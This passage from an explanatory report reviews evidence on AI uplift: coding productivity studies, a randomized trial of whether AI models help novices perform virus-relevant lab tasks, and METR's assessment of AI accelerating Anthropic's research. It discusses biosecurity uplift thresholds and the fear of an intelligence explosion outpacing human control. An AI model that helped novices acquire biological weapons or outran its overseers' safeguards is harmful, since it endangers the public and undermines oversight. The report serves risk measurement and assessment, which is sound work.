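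The gains from AI can also shrink when later stages of a project depend on human work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in online stores, but people did not download them more or spend more time on them overall.

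Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks such as reviewing code, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This means that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula with equal weights, where A is the amount of code and H is the human effort,

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If A and H both start at 1 and AI doubles the code, output rises by 21%. If AI increases the code to ten times the original amount, output rises by 26%, and more code would add almost nothing. The equal weights are only illustrative, but output has a similar ceiling with any weights.

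This study is not a trial, so its results could partly reflect people adopting a tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers checked for this by matching on earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) has the same problem. It reports that Microsoft engineers who adopted Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Those engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is the additional effect of the agents. The figure doesn't measure how much more Microsoft's customers received.

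A trial that measures business results directly has to randomise whole firms. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a trial of 515 startups that gave every firm AI models, credits and training. The researchers also told a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and those firms went on to earn 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The trial therefore shows that knowing where to use AI can raise a firm's revenue a lot, but it doesn't measure the effect of AI itself, because every firm had it.

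### What people believe about their own speed

A survey is much cheaper than a trial, but people who do a task with AI have no direct experience of how long it would have taken without it. The developers in METR's first trial could generally tell which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

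Some of the developers found working with AI less tiring, and people may mistake easier work for faster work. Time spent waiting for the AI is also easy to overlook. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls often turning to social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though less so during the trial.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although METR's trial, which studied a different group of people, measured a slowdown in that period.

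METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Self-reports like these, including those that AI companies collect from their own staff, are better evidence that people find AI useful than of how much faster they work.

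### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Coding agents keep a record of each session, so researchers can try to estimate uplift without asking anyone to give up AI. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It used an AI model to estimate, from a summary of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work, excluding anything that failed or was abandoned. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The resulting ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

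Both halves of that ratio are rough. METR measured the time spent by counting ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who types at 9:02, studies the output and types again at 9:31 is counted as working for only 20 minutes, which makes AI look faster. An AI model estimated how long the tasks would take without AI. For 34 transcripts, its estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of people's estimates, and usually higher. Nobody had timed a person doing those tasks without AI, so this check could only compare the model's estimates with other estimates.

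Transcripts also leave out everything that people do without an agent. If a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, so the overall speedup is only 2.5 times. The method also counts the full human time for Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. In a small sample, one staff member judged that such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated human time. If transcripts show ten hours of human work done in two, the speedup is five times, but it falls to about 2.7 times if 47% of that work had no value. Epoch AI treats its own AI-judged estimates for the engineers behind OpenAI's Codex as an upper bound because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

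METR also asked several staff members to estimate their own speedup for a few days, and every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts. In METR's first trial, developers' own estimates were far too high, so the transcript method, which gives even higher numbers, probably overstates uplift by a wide margin. Researchers could measure any overstatement by collecting transcripts during a randomised trial and comparing the transcript estimate with the trial's estimate for the same people. That trial would again need developers who are willing to do some of their work without AI.

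## Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

The programmers in METR's trials could do their tasks without AI, so METR measured how much faster they worked with it. In biology, AI companies worry about people who couldn't do the work without help. Few people can build a dangerous virus, and very few of those want to hurt anyone. Suppose one person in a million would start a deadly epidemic if they could. The expected number who would do so is 0.03 among 30,000 people with the skills, but it would rise to 30 if AI gave the same skills to 30 million people.

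### How companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model reaches a higher threshold, which covers new weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world who could do the work.

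The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts a model in its "High" category if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could do without the model, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. This wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

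Neither company gives a number for "significantly" or "meaningful". If AI raised the share of novices who succeed from 5% to 10%, a laboratory manager would still not hire these novices, but a security official might be alarmed. Trial designers have to choose the smallest effect they want to detect, because that determines how many participants the trial needs.

Companies have not waited for trial results before assigning risk levels to their models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats all three models in that family as High in biological and chemical risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as past the threshold for known weapons but short of the one for new weapons. A company can treat a model this way as a precaution, before anyone has shown that novices succeed more often with it.

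### From a virology test to a laboratory

Until about 2025, companies could argue that their models were safe in this respect because experts outscored them on biology benchmarks. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 then outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities. The gap has since grown. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for experts.

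A high score means the test can no longer rule out danger, but it doesn't show that a novice could use the answers. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran a randomized trial to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, about half of them from biological fields, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

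The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, and blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 had the internet and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group. Participants could read online forums but could not post on them or ask anyone for help.

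The participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

### What Active Site found

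Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). That second comparison is slightly less reliable, because people knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep coming. However, 64 people stayed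 in each group, so there is no sign that AI affected dropout.

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that AI helps at all at 86%. This is useful evidence of a modest benefit, but they chose this analysis after seeing the results.

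They also divided the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports 16 out of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into the later counts. A second statistical model, which accounted for the order of the steps, estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further, depending on the task.

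The success rates of 5% and 7% don't show how many novices could build a virus, because the trial differed from a real attempt. It was easier in some ways, since Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, since participants could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks.

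### How many people a trial needs

Active Site planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The work turned out to be much harder than expected for both groups, and too few people succeeded to measure the effect of AI precisely.

If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

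n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. With p₁ at 6.6%, the formula gives these group sizes:

| Success rate with AI | Compared with 6.6% | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1.5 times | about 1,090 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | about 320 |
| 19.8% | 3 times | about 100 |
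| 26.4% | 4 times | about 50 |

The Active Site researchers calculated that if AI doubled the odds of success, their trial had a 36% chance of detecting it. To detect a doubling reliably, a trial that tested for both help and harm would need more than four times as many people as Active Site had. Active Site tested only whether AI helps, which reduces the requirement to about 250 people per group.

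The trial therefore can't show that AI doesn't help novices, but it does rule out very large effects. Four of the 77 people using mid-2025 AI succeeded, so the true success rate was very unlikely to be above 13%. Despite o3's test results, models of that time could not turn a quarter of novices into competent virologists.

### Fourfold uplift on a computer

Trials done entirely on a computer ("in silico") have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

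The novices did worse with AI than the AI did alone. A novice who copies the model's answer to a written problem gets the model's score, so the fourfold gain mostly shows how much better AI is at these problems than a novice with a search engine. It provides little evidence about what the novice could do with the answer.

A hypothetical project shows how a large gain in knowledge can add little to the chance of success in the laboratory. The project has five steps that depend on knowing what to do and five that depend on skilled hands. A novice gets each knowledge step right 80% of the time without AI and 95% of the time with it, and each hands-on step right 70% of the time in either case. AI therefore raises the chance of finishing from 5.5% to 13%. Even perfect advice would raise it only to 17%, because the novice would still have to get all five hands-on steps right. Although AI more than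 doubles the success rate, a trial the size of Active Site's would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

Hands-on trials before Active Site's were too small to show whether AI helps. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a real biology task with either an AI reasoning model or only the internet. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. With only ten people, it would have had to be very large to be significant. For example, if four of five people succeeded with AI and one of five succeeded without it, a gap at least that large in favour of AI would arise by chance about one time in ten even if AI made no difference.

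AI companies had published few uplift trials of any kind by July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed seven companies, and only Anthropic had reported a trial that measured uplift in people. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Such a trial measures planning but doesn't show whether the plans would have worked.

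### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Some commentators took Active Site's result as proof that a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices, while others thought the models had not been good enough. Better models would remove the obstacle if it is bad advice, but would change little if it is a lack of tacit knowledge.

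Some of the participants' reports support the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the hand movements. During the trial, the AI group came to think AI was helping them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used AI more did not do better at cell culture.

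But bad advice also mattered in one task, which began with a planning stage on the computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, who read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks from that task. In the original data, 56 of the 77 people with AI seemed to have planned correctly, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on stage look like the main obstacle.

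The notebooks showed that many people had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice at the planning stage.

The 41% success rate is probably too high for novices in general, because the people who planned correctly may also have been the most careful at the bench. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a sound plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. Better advice to those 60 people could therefore plausibly have doubled the success rate at most, and this was one of three tasks in the core sequence.

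Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants most, and that they answer badly worded questions much better. They conclude that future trials could find more uplift. This is a good reason not to rely on the 2025 result for today's models, though a model that answers an old question correctly may still not get a novice through the work.

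The cell culture results also count against relying on tacit knowledge as a safeguard. More than half of the internet group succeeded at this task, which the researchers had expected to be hard without instruction. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity professionals may depend too much on would-be attackers' inexperience, since some forms of misuse would require only basic laboratory skills.

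### Novices or trained people

One argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them, and another is that the companies' lower thresholds concern people with little training. But someone with a few years in a laboratory needs much less help to become dangerous, so AI might make the decisive difference to that person first. One suggestion in the discussion of *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post about the Active Site trial, is to recruit large groups of doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers instead.

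It isn't obvious whether experts or novices gain more from AI. Experts already know much of what AI could tell them, so they have less room to improve. But they also ask better questions and notice wrong answers, skills that Active Site's participants lacked. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written plans. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the results only weakly suggest that experts benefit more.

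Later trials with experts found clearer gains in written plans. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, biologists with doctorates did almost twice as well on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In Anthropic's April 2026 results, experts with AI earned 64% of the available marks for such plans, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Plans written with Claude Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and none was complete.

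If any one of those failures would ruin the project, a plan with four is no more useful than a plan with seven. The falling count shows that the models are improving, but it doesn't measure how close they are to making a plan work. By mid-2026 there seemed to be no published trial of whether AI helps trained people at the laboratory bench, which is probably the most important gap in the evidence.

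The threshold for new weapons is even harder to test, because there is no answer key for work that no one has done. Anthropic relies on exercises in which teams of experts use a model and other experts grade the results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In a biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

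These opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide, because the biologists may have overestimated how much AI helped them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The feasibility scores are more informative, since they come from graders who judged the work itself. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not said what score would count as crossing the threshold, and he doubts that this method would detect a crossing before it happened.

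*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the tests on the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of this threshold. Its main criticism is that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, including three for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. With so few graders, replacing one lenient expert with a strict one could change the result. The review also suggests that one automated test gave the model a much smaller budget than the people it was compared with, which would make the model look less capable than it is.

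### Cost, delay and forecasts

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. One of the researchers who ran it, writing for METR, points out that major biology benchmarks cost in the same range, from about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test to $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun on new models, but AI now beats experts on most of them within months, so they soon can't be used to rule out danger.

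A trial with 320 people per group would cost about $8 million if every cost grew in proportion to the number of participants, but the real figure should be lower because most costs are fixed. Staff were harder to find than funding. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and the METR post recommends building permanent teams that could run a trial every six months.

Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, but in Active Site's trial the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out during that time. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session.

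The METR post therefore suggests that companies keep using quick tests for each release, and use the twice-yearly trials to check whether those tests are informative. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company can still strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one whose weights anyone can download. Safeguards also take months to build, so the post advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

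The trial changed some minds. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
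| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do, perhaps because people who have mastered a skill forget how hard it was to learn. But they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. The ratio of their two forecasts is 1.33, compared with 2 for the superforecasters, and the statistical model's estimate for the core tasks is 1.32. The match is partly luck, because only 17 virologists took part and the model's estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that they misjudged novices more than they misjudged AI's benefit.

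The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They therefore considered such trials informative, but a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise their estimate to only a little over twice the original 0.3%, because an outbreak depends on much besides skill.

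The forecasters did not expect to see anything like that soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right and the internet group stays at 6.6%, another trial of the same size would probably not detect a difference in either year. Detecting even the 2030 difference would take about 650 people per group. The forecasts may be too low, because they were made before the SecureBio and RAND analysis showed how many participants failed after the models gave them bad advice.

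## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

To measure how much AI speeds up an AI company's research as a whole, assessors compare the company's recent pace with its past pace, then try to work out how much of the difference AI caused. They can't compare research with and without AI directly, as a biology trial can with novices, because no company develops the same model both ways.

Faster AI research could lead to still faster research, because a better model speeds up the work that produces the next one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes some economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months. Fortune (2026) describes the fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly exceed people's ability to control them. Even a modest speedup leaves less time for precautions. A company that needs six months to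 build new safeguards can have them ready for its next model if models come a year apart, but not if they come every three months.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as two conditions. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Second, AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

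This threshold is more precise than the biology thresholds because it includes a number. But there is no agreed scale for "overall capabilities", and "plausible" could mean anything from a serious possibility to a strong probability.

Anthropic's earlier evidence came partly from a survey of staff who used its models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little information about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

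In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the company look further from the threshold than its evidence justified.

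METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of the company, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

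### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. It did not try the unreleased models itself.

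Their main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best scores on the index have tended to rise along a straight line, so METR measured acceleration by dividing the slope after October 2025 by the slope before it. The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval allows only for errors in each model's score. A new model may pass more tasks than an old one, but the size of its lead in points depends on how much harder the extra tasks are. When METR changed its assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection that no measure of AI has steps of equal size therefore matters a lot in practice here.

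Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This judgment also relied on non-public information, which Anthropic had the right to redact. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers go faster.

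METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, and it took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Outside readers can examine the 1.9 figure and its assumptions, but they have to trust METR's judgment in going from that figure to "about twice as fast".

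Even if the ratio of 1.9 is right, it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met its own threshold. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR used the average over about nineteen months, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% above that average, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The 1.9 could also be too low, because Anthropic's models now pass nearly everything on some benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

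### One jump or a faster trend

Suppose a company's models have gained 15 points a year on an index, and then gain 30 in a single year. That is two years of progress in one, but it may not be a lasting acceleration. Next year's gain will be 30 again if the yearly rate has doubled, but only 15 if one unusually good model added 15 points on top of the old trend.

Anthropic's public models fit the idea of a jump fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those models could see one large step at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding the recent unreleased models makes that view harder to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

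A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from Mythos, the ratio is 1.69. These are quick refits of a published graph, with few models after the break, but they show that the pace could have risen substantially without doubling. Epoch AI found an earlier example of this combination in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models.

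With so few models, the measured change in growth depends heavily on the chosen starting point. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of earlier 2026 data, measured the slope before and after a chosen model. When the break was at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The later break leaves little data besides Mythos Preview to determine the new slope, so one very good model looks like a large change in trend.

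The estimate also depends on which companies are included. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and few people thought AI agents had caused that. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. This would also help explain the lower figure for all developers, because the earlier period already includes OpenAI's faster progress.

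This is a serious alternative explanation for late 2025. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a large part then. The explanation is harder to assess for October 2026, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause by then.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR put AI's share of the acceleration in October 2026 at roughly 80%, but called this estimate subjective and substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. That probably satisfies a policy that only requires AI to be a plausible cause, but it would fail a stricter one that requires AI to double the pace by itself.

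Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, but other causes remain possible. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. The company's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

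Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of that acceleration may be less than half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI helps them produce ideas faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, and some of the extra progress comes from that added computing power.

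Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If labour and experiment compute both rise to 2.5 times their old level, software progress also becomes 2.5 times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applies to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, AI's direct share is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%.

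Whether 44% is the right answer depends on what the assessor wants to know. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, a forecaster should count the purchase as an effect of AI. Tadepalli concludes that a regulator might prefer to separate the effect of computing power from that of AI, because a government can restrict computing power for experiments more easily than it can stop researchers from using AI.

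### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra worked backwards from METR's result and estimated that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, because researchers are only one of several inputs to progress.

The calculation begins with "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software, such as improved algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose effective compute used to grow by three units a year, two from software and one from training compute. To double that growth to six units while training compute still contributes one, software has to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before. If each used to contribute one unit, software has to contribute three to double the total. Cotra therefore estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and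 widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speedup and AI's share are uncertain.

The next step is from software to labour. If researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of each:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, the labour speedup has to equal the square of the software speedup. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires a labour speedup of 4 to 9 times.

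The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If labour has weight w, the required speedup is the software speedup raised to the power 1/w:

| Weight on labour | Labour speedup needed for 2 times the software progress | Labour speedup needed for 3 times the software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
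| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

The less labour matters, the more of it a company needs to make up for experiments that haven't sped up. More experiment compute reduces the labour needed. If Anthropic has twice the experiment compute it would have had on its old path, the range for labour at equal weights falls from 4–9 to 2–4.5.

Cotra's last step raises the estimate to about 10. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. For example, a 2.5-fold software speedup needs 6.25 times the labour at first. If each further gain then takes 25% more combined input, labour at equal weights has to rise by another factor of 1.25², or 1.56, for a total of about 9.8. The 25% is invented, and Cotra says the estimate could plausibly be substantially higher or lower than 10.

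A tenfold labour speedup means that every researcher does ten days' worth of thinking, reading, talking and coding each day. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speedup serial labour acceleration, and considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely when Anthropic's staff first reported large benefits from Mythos.

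Cotra notes that the tenfold figure matches what Anthropic's staff say. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they reported being about 12 times faster on average with the best internal model. METR was right to treat the polls as very loose evidence, since the developers in its first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI has doubled the pace, so the tenfold figure is not evidence that it has. Someone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers are working ten times as fast has reason to suspect that AI caused less of the acceleration, that experiment compute grew, or that the pace didn't double.

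Cotra then argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, though it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty in the starting figure. If each of three generations of models multiplies the pace by 1.3, the pace ends at 2.2 times its original level, compared with 8 times if each generation doubles it.

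### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI has published much more about what its researchers do with AI, but no estimate of how much faster its models are improving as a result. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

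Researchers were also contributing code faster and running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. An internal channel where they ask other teams for technical help had become less active. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments reported falling attendance, and one had stopped holding them.

Most of these numbers measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much running time as one that spends all night finding a serious bug. Spending also rises whether the extra work is useful or wasted.

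More experiments don't necessarily lead to proportionally more discoveries either. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Suppose a team has 40 ideas. Without AI, it tests the 10 most promising, and three work. With AI, it tests all 40, and two of the other 30 also work. The team has run four times as many experiments but has only two-thirds more useful results. OpenAI also notes that its computing power has grown considerably since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

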